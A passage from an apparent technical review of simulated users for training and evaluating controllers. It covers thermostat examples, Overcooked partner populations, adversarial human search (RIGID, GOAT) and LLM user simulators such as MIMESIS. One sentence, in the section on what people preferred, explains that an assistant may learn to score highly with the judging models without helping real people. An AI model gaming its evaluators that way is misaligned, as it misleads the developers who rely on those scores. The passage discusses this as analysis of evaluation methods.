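| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The last column is the most worrying, because many methods for learning preferences assume that people already know what they want. A robot that assumed this left four of the five learners worse off than having no robot. The greedy learner lost 3.95 points with it but gained 2.13 with a robot that had the right model, a difference of 6.08. The first robot presumably treats an early guess as a settled preference and keeps playing that machine, so the person never finds out about the others.

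The loss in reward also depends on which learner is mistaken for which. Treating a greedy learner as a Thompson learner gives a reward 4.31 below the best in the row, while the reverse mistake gives a reward only 0.33 below the best in the row. A symmetric measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict both losses.

The robot that assumed a greedy learner helped every learner except the Gittins learner, which hardly needs help. The robot built for the Gittins learner was the worst on average. Chan and colleagues write that it hurt performance across the board, but it helped the optimistic learner by 0.74. A designer who has to guess how users learn might reasonably start with the greedy assumption, though the simulated learners followed six textbook strategies, and the best choice could differ with real people.

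Some diagonal entries are too low. A robot that knows it is helping a Gittins learner could follow every suggestion and lose nothing, but the trained robot lost 0.71. Chan and colleagues attribute this to their approximate training method. Losses of that size elsewhere in the matrix may have the same cause, but a loss of 3.95 almost certainly comes from using the wrong model of the human.

### Choosing the people for the test

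A cross-evaluation shows little if the same controller is best for all its users. For example, ten slightly different versions of the patient occupant would all lead to a 3 °C setback, so every entry in the matrix would look good.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose test partners with this in mind for the cooking game Overcooked and a football simulation. They first give simulated partners different tastes by adding or subtracting points for particular events, such as picking up an onion. They train each partner together with a best response, a controller made for that partner alone. Then they choose partners whose best responses behave as differently as possible. To find them, they count the events in each best response's play, put the similarities between these counts in a table, and look for the group whose table has the largest determinant. For two best responses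 with counts scaled to the same length, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is their similarity, so it is 0 if they play identically and 1 if they have nothing in common. Finally, the researchers add less skilled versions of the chosen partners from earlier in training.

Choosing test partners by their behaviour works less well, because partners who behave differently may need the same response. Simulator Y and the real quick occupant behave differently at 2 °C, but a test that included both would test the same decision twice.

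The score for each partner is the controller's return divided by the best response's return. With the patient occupant, the 1 °C setback would score 0.85 / 2.00, or 43%. Dividing by the best response's return makes easy and difficult partners comparable. This works in Overcooked, where a team cannot serve fewer than zero soups, but it works badly when returns can be negative. A 3 °C setback with the quick occupant would score −143%, and if the best possible return were close to zero, a small loss would look very large. Measuring regret in points avoids this problem.

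Wang and colleagues summarize the scores by averaging the middle half, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. This excludes the lowest scores, which matter most for a controller that will interact with people. With 20 partners, the controller could fail completely with five and still get a perfect summary score. The researchers also recommend reporting the spread, but the measure they give as an example, the range of the middle half, excludes the same five partners.

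Their tests still showed a weakness that could go unnoticed in average returns. Relative to the best response, controllers did worse with skilled partners than with mediocre ones, and training with more partners helped less when the test partners were skilled. In the football game, a controller trained only with copies of itself reached 20% of the best response's return, while the other six methods reached 66% to 81%.

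### Whether simulators rank controllers as people do

Often a designer only wants to know which of several controllers is best. A simulator that exaggerates every user's patience equally might still rank the controllers correctly. Kendall's τ is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairs that the rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

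Rank agreement is closer to the designer's purpose than behavioural similarity, but it doesn't measure regret, which depends more on mistakes at the top of the ranking than on those lower down. For the quick occupant, the correct order of setbacks is 1, 2, 3. Simulator Y gives 1, 3, 2, with a τ of 0.33 and no regret, because the best setback is still first. A simulator that gives an override probability of 0.32 at 2 °C, instead of 0.40, produces the order 2, 1, 3. Its τ is also 0.33, but a designer who follows it loses 0.30 points because it ranks the wrong setback first.

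Wang and colleagues compared rankings of five Overcooked training methods with rankings from games with people. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which also has a maximum of 1:

| Partners in the test | Coordination Ring kitchen | Counter Circuit kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitation of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Partners trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

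This evidence is encouraging but thin. With five methods, swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90, and all the tests ranked self-play last, so only the order of the other four was in question. The imitation of human play ranked the human favourite in Counter Circuit third, even though it was the only one of the three fitted to human data.

How well simulated users rank search systems is partly separate from how realistically they behave. A classifier could easily tell the simulated search sessions in *AutoSim* from real ones, yet the simulated searchers ranked search systems much as official assessors did, with a τ of 0.72. A language model that only judged the relevance of the results, with no persona, reached 0.79. Agreement with the assessors depends on recognizing relevant passages, which does not require acting like a person.

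*SimEval-IR* (2026) tested how well realism measures predict whether a simulator ranks web search systems as real users do. The best predictor was the difference between simulated and real users in the distribution of how far down the results they clicked. Simulators with a smaller difference ranked the systems better, but the correlation was only −0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. For a classifier that distinguishes real from simulated sessions, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. Several correlations were much stronger within one of the two datasets, so a realism measure may predict ranking agreement in one setting but not in another.

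Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found the same split in six simulators of software agents' users. The simulator that ranked agents best was not the one that behaved most like real users. The researchers also told simulated users to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This bias was easier to see in the ranking than in the behaviour. When it affected all the favoured agent's sessions, a measure of ranking agreement identified the biased sets almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), while the best measure from earlier work reached 0.64. When it affected only a tenth of those sessions, ranking agreement did little better than guessing (0.55), so a mild bias could pass unnoticed.

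The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, but the same language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions. Any bias in its labels could therefore affect both rankings and make them agree more closely than they should.

### What people preferred

The most direct measure of a simulator is how well a controller trained with it performs with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this for chatbots in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained four assistants from the same small language model, each with a different simulated user, and kept the training algorithm and the language models that judged the conversations the same.

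Three of the simulated users were a language model playing a role. Role-play 1 received a goal and instructions to act like a user. Role-play 2 began with a real user's opening message, and role-play 3 had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth simulator was the same language model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a fifth simulator on conversations from a different period and kept it out of assistant training. The judges' scores, out of 100, were:

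| Tested with | No training | Trained with role-play 1 | Role-play 2 | Role-play 3 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play 2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play 3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In tests by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest with every simulator, including role-play simulators it had not been trained with. Its lead over the assistant trained with role-play 1 was 0.2 points with role-play 1 and 9.8 points with the held-out simulator. Testing each assistant only with its own training simulator would have made role-play 1 look like the best choice, at 88.5 against 82.5 for the fine-tuned simulator.

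The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two of three assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued from there for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair:

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play 1 against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
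| Fine-tuned against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against role-play 1 | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with role-play 1 raised the assistant's score by 20 points with its own simulator and by 12 with the held-out one, but people had no detectable preference for it. Cross-evaluation therefore ranked these three assistants correctly but greatly overstated the benefit of the weaker training. One likely reason is that cross-evaluation changes the simulated user but keeps the same judging models, so an assistant that has learned to get high scores from the judging models keeps that advantage with every simulator.

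The effect of training with an unrealistic user also depended on the task. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with role-play 1. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Those tasks often have a correct answer, so less depends on how the user reacts. The human study covered only writing, where the benchmark gaps were among the largest, so the 58% preference may be too high for other tasks.

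Replacing the language model behind role-play 3 with newer models, one of them more than twice as large, brought no significant gain on WildBench. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did help, and the assistant trained with the largest version beat the untrained assistant in 75.0% of conversations, up from 68.4%. For heating, this suggests fitting simulated occupants to thermostat records before paying for a better language model to play them.

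### Searching for plausible people who make the controller fail

Cross-evaluation can reveal a failure only if the matrix includes a simulated user who causes it. Another approach is to search for such users automatically. An unrestricted search can always find one, such as an occupant who immediately overrides every setback, so the search is useful only if it stays close to realistic behaviour.

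He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, built a method called RIGID for robots that help people physically. It keeps the robot's policy fixed and trains a simulated person h to maximize

−R(h) − λ × D(h, h₀)

Here R(h) is the robot's return with that person, h₀ is the original simulated person, and D measures how differently the two behave. The weight λ sets the penalty for unnatural behaviour. At λ = 0 the search is for the most harmful person it can find, and a very large λ keeps it close to h₀.

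The heating example is simple enough to solve by hand. Take the controller that picks 3 °C, and let h₀ be the patient occupant, who overrides that setback with probability 0.20. If the probability changes to p, the return is 3 − 5p. For D, use the chi-squared distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is (p − 0.20)² / (0.20 × 0.80). The maximum is then at p = 0.20 + 0.4/λ, as long as that is no more than 1:

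| λ | Chance of override | Controller's return |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

The controller that picks 1 °C is much more robust. At λ = 1, the search raises the patient occupant's override probability only from 0.05 to 0.12, and the return falls from 0.85 to 0.64.

A robot's partner moves an arm through many positions, so no simple formula gives D. He and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the original person's movements from the invented person's. Training pushes its output towards −1 for original movements and +1 for invented ones. If a movement has probability p₀ under the original person and p₁ under the invented one, the ideal output is

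(p₁ − p₀) / (p₁ + p₀)

A movement equally likely from both gets 0, and one three times as likely from the invented person gets 0.5. The method alternates between improving the invented person and improving the discriminator, so the discriminator learns to spot new ways of causing trouble as the person learns them.

Each value of λ produces one invented person, whom He and colleagues plot as a point. The horizontal axis is naturalness, the share of movements that the discriminator classifies as the original person's, and the vertical axis is harm to the robot's return, rescaled from 0 to 1. Small changes in λ can cause sudden jumps in naturalness, so RIGID finds the largest jump and tries more values of λ there. For each robot policy, they trained 54 invented people, which took about 650 CPU core-hours.

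The outermost points form the frontier, which shows the greatest harm the search could find at each level of naturalness. The area under the frontier summarizes the robot's robustness in one number, and a smaller area is better. Because the area weights every level of naturalness equally, a robot that improves only with very unnatural people can gain as much as one that improves with nearly ordinary people, so the whole curve is more informative than the number. The frontier also doesn't show how often a harmful movement occurs, and a poor search makes the robot look safer because it misses failures.

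### The itch-scratching robot

He and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for a seated person. The itch is at one of two places on the person's arm, and only the person knows which. The robot succeeds if it keeps meaningful contact with the spot for 25 of the 100 time steps, and it loses points for touching the person elsewhere. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with.

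RIGID found many failures at naturalness levels between 0.4 and 0.8, including some in which the robot hit the person's head. To see whether the search had missed anything worse, the researchers had the robot help eight novices in virtual reality. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, then deliberately tried to make it fail. All the novices' and expert's movements lay inside the frontiers of the two robot policies tested, so RIGID had found movements that were at least as natural and did more harm. The expert also found it easier to make the robot with the larger area fail, and did so just by stretching out an arm. Tests with eight novices and one expert cannot show that the frontier contains every failure, but the search did better than this manual attempt.

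To check the naturalness score, another 15 novices compared RIGID's movements with similarly scored movements from the earlier users and rated which were closer to the reference movements. They saw no large difference, as expected from the similar scores.

The researchers then compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate with the usual simulated person |
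|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Training with three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM, which infers a person's hidden traits | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary training plus RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

In He and colleagues' table, PALM does worse than ordinary training, at 0.668 against 0.630, although they write that existing robustness methods improve on ordinary training. PALM also trained with itches anywhere on both arms instead of at two points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its method. Training with three people improved the area but made the robot fail more often with an ordinary partner. The differences of about 0.04 are hard to interpret because two robots with ordinary training and different random seeds already had visibly different frontiers.

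The improvement from 0.630 to 0.473 is more convincing. It came from devoting 15% of training to the harmful simulated people RIGID had found, and success with the usual simulated person stayed at 100%. But RIGID also supplied the final test, using the same definition of naturalness. A test with real users would show whether the gain extends beyond that definition.

"Natural" in these experiments means close to a simulated person. The discriminator learned from 40 recordings, about ten minutes in total, of one simulated person with one robot. The 15 judges also compared movements with that reference, so they confirmed a resemblance to the simulation. In the heating example, a search that starts from the patient occupant must lower λ to about 0.67 to reach the quick occupant's override probability of 0.80, so a real and perhaps common kind of person would count as rather unnatural. Recordings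 of real people would help if those people were as varied as the controller's future users.

The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it may accept a movement that nobody would perform if each arm position looks ordinary. A thermostat search with the same limitation could produce an occupant who corrects the temperature by 1 °C every fifteen minutes all night, because each correction is normal on its own.

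### Failures that a better controller could avoid

RIGID looks for low returns, but some people produce low returns with any controller. The occupant who overrides everything gives −2 points at all three setbacks, so the regret is zero whichever one the controller chooses. A search for the worst case will still pick this person.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for high regret instead. Their method, GOAT, starts with a generative model trained on 100,000 games of Overcooked between simulated cooks. The model can turn a short list of numbers into a new cook, and similar lists give similar cooks. The search changes the list but not the model, so it cannot produce a cook that sabotages the kitchen unless the model had already learned sabotage.

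For each invented cook, Chaudhary and colleagues estimate regret as the cook's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the controller. A cook who does nothing scores zero with anyone, so its regret is zero and a search for high regret doesn't select it. When the researchers searched for low scores instead, they kept finding one kind of useless partner, such as a cook standing still in a corner. Searching for high regret produced new kinds of partner as the controller improved.

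They used these partners to train the controller and then tested it with 40 people in two kitchens. In the more complex kitchen, it scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In the other, the difference was not significant, perhaps because both methods were close to the best possible score. The result supports training on such partners, but it doesn't show that the generated partners resemble real people, since the generative model had learned only from simulated play.

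Playing with a copy is also an imperfect standard, because two cooks who both like chopping onions and hate washing up may do badly together even though a different partner could do well with either. The estimated regret would then be too low, and the search might miss a person the controller could learn to help.

A heating designer cannot use this shortcut because an occupant and a thermostat have different jobs. For each invented occupant, the designer would have to train a new controller, or at least try a set of existing ones and take the best score. The search would also need limits based on real records. Without them, a controller that uses a 3 °C setback has the highest regret with an occupant who never overrides a 2 °C setback and always overrides a 3 °C one. The controller scores −2 when it could have scored 2, so its regret is 4. Few people can have such a sharp limit, and a controller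 that gave up large setbacks to protect against them would lose savings in many other homes.

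## Building a population of simulated users

A population of simulated users is a set from which the training program picks one user at the start of each episode. For heating, a designer might describe each occupant by four traits: preferred temperature, patience before an override, hours at home, and response to price, which is how much colder a room the household accepts when electricity is expensive. The patient and quick occupants form a population of two that differ only in patience. A useful population needs more occupants, and they must differ in the ways real households do.

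### Types found in the records

Clustering groups recorded people with similar habits, and the designer then builds one simulated occupant for each group. This method produced the two types of Quebec household. Each simulated occupant summarizes real people, and a designer can easily inspect a handful of types.

*Personalised Building Controls Based on Individual Thermal Preferences* (Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues, 2025) clustered 230 people from European offices in the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, a public collection of comfort surveys. Each person had reported several times whether they wanted the room cooler (−1), unchanged (0) or warmer (+1). The paper grouped people by their mean vote and the season using k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each person to the nearest group average and recalculates the averages. The resulting archetypes were "Frost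 Followers" (mean vote −0.50), "Neutrals" (+0.01) and "Heat Huggers" (+0.46). A separate statistical model for each archetype then predicted votes from air temperature, humidity, clothing, activity and season, and was right about 65% of the time. Accuracy is probably lower for new people, because the researchers assigned people to archetypes using all their votes, including the ones in the test.

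The archetypes also fail to separate people's preferences from the temperature of their rooms. Someone in an overheated office will usually vote for cooler air and be grouped with the Frost Followers, whatever temperature they prefer. Someone who wants the room cooler half the time and warmer the other half averages zero and is grouped with the Neutrals, along with people who never want a change. Clustering people by the temperature at which they stop wanting a change, and by how much that temperature varies, would avoid both problems.

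The researchers tested the archetypes in a simulated Amsterdam office with three occupants, choosing the setpoint by numerical optimization rather than reinforcement learning. In winter, a controller that adjusted to whoever was present reached 82% of the best achievable comfort, compared with 76% for a single compromise temperature and 45% for a fixed 19 °C. It used 1.53 kWh per occupied hour, compared with 1.46 for the compromise temperature and 1.01 for the fixed 19 °C. The votes were real, but no real occupant tried the controller. The comfort score came from the same archetype models that the controller used to choose temperatures, so it is not evidence of whether people would be comfortable.

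### Groups defined by age and sex

A designer can also define the groups in advance and check whether a controller serves some of them worse than others. Zaregarizi and Yavari (May 2026), in *OccuReward*, built four profiles from the same database and used them to score a controller in the CityLearn simulator. A language model wrote the controller's reward function. In the first two rounds it received only energy goals and results, and in the third it also received each group's satisfaction:

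| Profile | Age | Preferred range | Satisfaction, rounds 1 and 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 18–35 | 23.6–27.7 °C | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Older women | 65–95 | 21.3–23.8 °C | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Middle-aged women | 40–55 | 21.9–26.2 °C | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| "Health sensitive" | 45–60 | 22.1–27.9 °C | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Satisfaction is 1 inside the preferred range and falls to 0 over a margin of 0.5 to 2 °C outside it, depending on the group. Zaregarizi and Yavari summarize the inequality between n groups with satisfactions S₁ to Sₙ as

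1 − (S₁ + … + Sₙ)² / (n × (S₁² + … + Sₙ²))

This measure is zero when all groups are equally satisfied. It fell from 0.19 to 0.008 in the third round, and a combined cost score improved by 3.2% but was still about 5% worse than that of a simple rule-based controller. Reporting results by group is useful because the average satisfaction of 0.60 in the first round did not show that one group's satisfaction was 0.12.

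The improvement is hard to trust. Zaregarizi and Yavari write that older women need warmer rooms and that the new reward helped justify the extra heating, but their table gives older women the coolest of the four temperature ranges. The third-round scores fit a building kept close to 24 °C. They also write that the controller could not set zone temperatures directly, so it is unclear how a new reward changed comfort so much.

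The profiles have problems too. Each range excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the temperatures at which people in the group had felt comfortable. The ranges also depend on which buildings the survey covered, and only 298 records came from older women. The published definition of the "health sensitive" profile gives an age band but no health condition. Each group has only one simulated member, so the study cannot show how much older women differ from each other. It also did not validate its results with real occupants.

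### Drawing traits together

Clusters leave out everyone who falls between the types. A designer can fill the gaps by estimating how each trait varies across households and drawing new occupants from that distribution.

Drawing each trait separately would lose the correlations between them. Suppose 20% of households are at home all day and 20% want at least 22 °C. With independent draws, 4% of simulated households would have both traits. If half of the real households at home all day want at least 22 °C, the real figure is 10%, so the controller would train too rarely on the people most likely to object when it lowers the temperature during the day.

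To keep a correlation ρ between two traits, a designer can draw two independent numbers z₁ and z₂ from a standard normal distribution, use z₁ for the first trait, and use

ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

for the second. Suppose preferred temperature averages 21 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and patience is 60 × exp(0.7v) minutes, where v is the second number. If people who like warmth tend to be less patient, with ρ = −0.6, then a draw of z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5 gives v = −0.2. This occupant prefers 22.5 °C and waits 52 minutes. Ignoring the correlation would give the same person 85 minutes of patience.

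One number cannot describe a household's timetable, so the designer could copy a whole recorded week from a household with similar traits. Response to price is harder to model, because records from a household that has always paid a flat rate do not show how it would respond to changing prices.

The fit also has to separate real differences between households from chance. Even if every household overrides 25% of setbacks, the rates observed over ten events will have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. A designer who treats those rates as traits will create some simulated households that are much more tolerant of setbacks than any real one, and others that are much less tolerant. A hierarchical model corrects for this by estimating the differences between households together with the chance variation within each one.

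### Partners saved at different stages of training

Without records, reinforcement learning can produce the simulated people too. Researchers developed the main methods between 2021 and 2024, mostly in Overcooked. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple one called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 cooks separately, each with a copy of itself and a different random seed, so that they settle on different conventions.
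2. Save each cook at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners with three levels of skill.
3. Freeze the partners and train a new controller with them, picking one at random for each game.

Frozen partners cannot adjust to the controller, so the controller has to learn to adjust to them.

Including the unskilled versions mattered most. Paired with a held-out imitation of human play, the controller's team averaged 10.6 deliveries per game when the controller had trained with these versions too, but 4.7 when it had trained only with the finished cooks. One likely reason is that people often stand still, which a fully trained cook rarely does. Varying the partners' neural-network designs as well did not improve the score (9.9).

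Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with various controllers. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play controller delivered the most soup, and people preferred this controller to the others, including one trained with an imitation of human play. For heating, a designer could similarly save copies of a simulated resident at several stages of learning how the thermostat works.

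However, all 96 partners learned to maximize the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where every partner makes onion soup because it is the efficient choice. The resulting controller interferes with a person who would rather cook with tomatoes. Similarly, a pool of simulated occupants who all minimize their bills would leave out people who happily pay for warmth.

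### Partners rewarded for differing

Different random seeds don't guarantee different habits. In maximum-entropy population training, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, give partners a bonus for variety. In each situation x, the method averages the probability of action a over all n partners:

π̄(a | x) = (π₁(a | x) + … + πₙ(a | x)) / n

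A partner that takes action a then receives

R − α × log π̄(a | x)

where R is the ordinary reward and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 0.04, an action to which the partners give an average probability of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.004, and one with an average of 0.1 earns 0.092. The bonus raises the entropy of the average policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the possible actions. Zhao and colleagues trained five partners this way, saved each at three stages, and trained a controller that practised more often with the partners it found hardest.

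When paired with real people, this controller scored higher on average across five kitchens than one trained with Fictitious Co-Play, and about as high as two people playing together. The comparisons with self-play and one other method are weaker because those results came from an earlier study. In tests with an imitation of human play, training with five varied partners also gave better results than training with ten from Fictitious Co-Play.

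The entropy bonus cannot distinguish differences between partners from randomness within each partner. Suppose two cooks can pass a counter on either side. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the entropy of their average policy is log 2, or 0.69. If both choose a side at random each time, it is also 0.69. In Zhao and colleagues' Counter Circuit kitchen, the entropy reached 1.791 at the two largest values of α. The maximum with six actions is log 6, about 1.792, so those partners were probably acting almost at random. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) instead uses a bonus based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average policy minus the average of the partners' individual entropies. It is 0.69 for the first pair of cooks and zero for the second.

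Partners can also move differently and still need the same response. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to score badly with each other so that each follows a different convention. The paper's user study confirmed that people follow several conventions. The convention found by ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where the convention mattered.

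### A model that generates partners

Any list of partners is finite. In GAMMA, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replace the list with a generative model. An encoder compresses a recorded game into z, a list of 16 numbers that describes the player's style. A decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximizes

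sum over steps of log p(action | z, game so far) − β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term favours accurate predictions. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps q, the encoder's distribution for z, close to a standard normal distribution N(0, I). The training program can then draw a new z from N(0, I) before every game, and the decoder plays as a new cook, often with a style between those in the data.

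The games can come from simulated cooks, people or both. In the human-adaptive version, Liang and colleagues first trained the model on 100,000 simulated games, adjusted it with a few dozen human ones, and drew each z from a normal distribution centred on the average human style. They tested nine controllers with 80 people:

| Partners in training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
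| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play + GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi + GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Maximum entropy + GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human games + GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The generative model improved every simulated population, although the gain for maximum entropy in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. With human games alone, it helped in one kitchen but had a lower average in the other. In Liang and colleagues' table, the human-adaptive version led the best earlier method by 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter, though the latter lead was not statistically significant. They instead write that it surpassed the most competitive baselines by 60% and 43%.

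These results reverse Strouse and colleagues' finding that Fictitious Co-Play beats training with imitated people. The amount of training data may explain part of the reversal. Liang and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play pool had 24 partners, while Strouse and colleagues' had 96. Strouse and colleagues also had less human data to imitate than Liang and colleagues did, with only five games per kitchen, half of which they kept for testing.

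The CoMeDi population failed in the second kitchen because none of its partners used tomatoes. The generative model was trained on those partners, so it didn't use tomatoes either. A generative model can fill the gaps between the styles in its training data, but nothing in its training would lead it to produce a strategy that is missing from all that data.

In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the random draws from such a model with their search for high-regret cooks.

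### Occupants with written personas

Language models have made it easy to produce a population of simulated users by writing descriptions of them. In *LLM Driven Agent-Based Evaluation Framework for Occupant-Centric HVAC Control* (Sasaki, Techasarntikul and colleagues, BuildSys 2025), GPT-4o played 50 occupants of a five-room building on a simulated summer day. Each persona specified age, gender, body mass index, clothing, activity and thermal preference. The model also received a log of what that occupant had felt and done so far, and it returned a comfort vote and a room to move to.

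With every room at 25 °C, discomfort persisted because the occupants wanted different temperatures. Setting the rooms to different temperatures between 24 and 26 °C let occupants move to one that suited them, and more of them voted neutral. A controller that learned each room's setpoint from the votes produced the largest share of neutral votes, but improved slowly at first. The simulated occupants could change rooms, which the Quebec model does not include, but they could not override a setpoint. Sasaki and colleagues did not validate them against real occupants and list a comparison with real data as future work.

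*A large language model-based agent framework for simulating building users* adds incentive payments to the simulation. Its occupants have personas based on survey data, and they adjust their air conditioning in response to the payments and their past experience. A survey can establish who the occupants are, but a designer would still need records from real demand-response events to check how much a given payment changes their setpoints.

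Large populations of this kind are slow to simulate. *Negotiating Comfort* describes each of 116 residents with opposing adjectives such as "frugal" or "wasteful", and has them agree on one temperature a day for their building. Simulating 30 days took about 13 hours, or roughly ten seconds per decision. All the residents were simulated. The proportion of positive traits was an experimental setting, and in one of the three buildings every resident was easygoing, selfless and cooperative. This is useful for seeing what the traits do, but few real buildings probably have such residents.

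### Difficult customers in MIMESIS

When general-purpose language models play the users, an assistant looks more successful than it is with real users (Zhou, Sun and colleagues). Newer models still have this problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) reports that an agent's success rate on the same kind of task was 82% to 84% when three newer models played the customers. With simulators built specifically to imitate users, the rate was within about 10 percentage points of the rate with real users.

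Phan and colleagues built such a simulator and trained it to show 13 patterns of difficult behaviour. These include judging an answer by a standard the user never stated, adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and dropping a request halfway through. To find the patterns, the researchers had GPT-5.6 label 2,155 real conversations in which users had also reported their private thoughts, then merge similar labels. Unstated standards were by far the most common pattern, at 285 cases compared with 94 for added requirements. The patterns therefore have a basis in real conversations, but GPT-5.6 started from 16 categories that the researchers supplied, and the final list stays close to them.

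The simulator then practised these behaviours in customer-support scenarios, a third of which called for no difficult behaviour at all. A judge scored how clearly the behaviour appeared (e), its timing (p), its naturalness (n) and its consistency with the facts of the scenario (c):

reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

Consistency has little weight here. A simulated customer that contradicts the facts of its own case can still earn 90% of the maximum.

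Phan and colleagues next trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both in eight environments with nine user models that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Turning the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes during training raised the average to 31.1.

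Winning with all nine test users is good evidence that the agent did not merely learn the quirks of one simulator. But all nine are language models, and Suh and colleagues found that performance can rise 12 points with a held-out simulator without detectably improving with people. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the 13 patterns, since MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in training data and size too.

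### When more variety helps

Adding a simulated user helps if real people behave like it and their behaviour changes what the controller should do. Otherwise it can waste training or make the controller worse.

In a population with equal numbers of patient and quick occupants, a 2 °C setback has the best average return, at 1.00, compared with 0.775 for 1 °C and 0.50 for 3 °C. If invented occupants who always accept 1 °C and always override anything larger make up more than 7% of the population, 1 °C has the best average instead. If no such people exist, choosing 1 °C loses more than a fifth of the return. Occupants who override everything do less harm, because they don't change which setback has the best average. But if they make up 30% of the population, 30% of the training evenings contain no information about which setback to choose.

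Written instructions can easily produce implausible simulated users. Phan and colleagues cite *RealUserSim* (2026), which found that language models exaggerate behaviours that researchers describe by hand, and that the exaggeration depends on the model. Consistent with this, Triaridis and colleagues got better results with traits from real conversations than with invented personas.

A larger population is more likely to include a rare behaviour, but only if the simulator can produce it. If 1% of a simulator's draws show some habit, a population of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a population of 300 has a 5% chance. But 10,000 simulated occupants with different constants for the Quebec curve would all ignore how long they had been cold.

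### Holding out whole types

The test population also needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose a designer has five types of simulated occupant, with 200 members each, and holds out 20% of them at random for testing. All five types will almost certainly appear in both training and testing, so the test measures only how the controller handles new members of familiar types. To measure how it handles an unfamiliar type, the designer has to hold out all 200 members of one type, train on the other four types, test on the one held out, and repeat this for each type.

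The types of simulated user should reflect what the controller needs to do. Loo and colleagues pair every partner in a population of 16 with every other, and count two partners as having the same style if they score about as well together as each does with a copy of itself. Clear groups appeared in three of their five kitchens. The groups were less distinct in the two simplest kitchens, probably because there are fewer ways to play them well.

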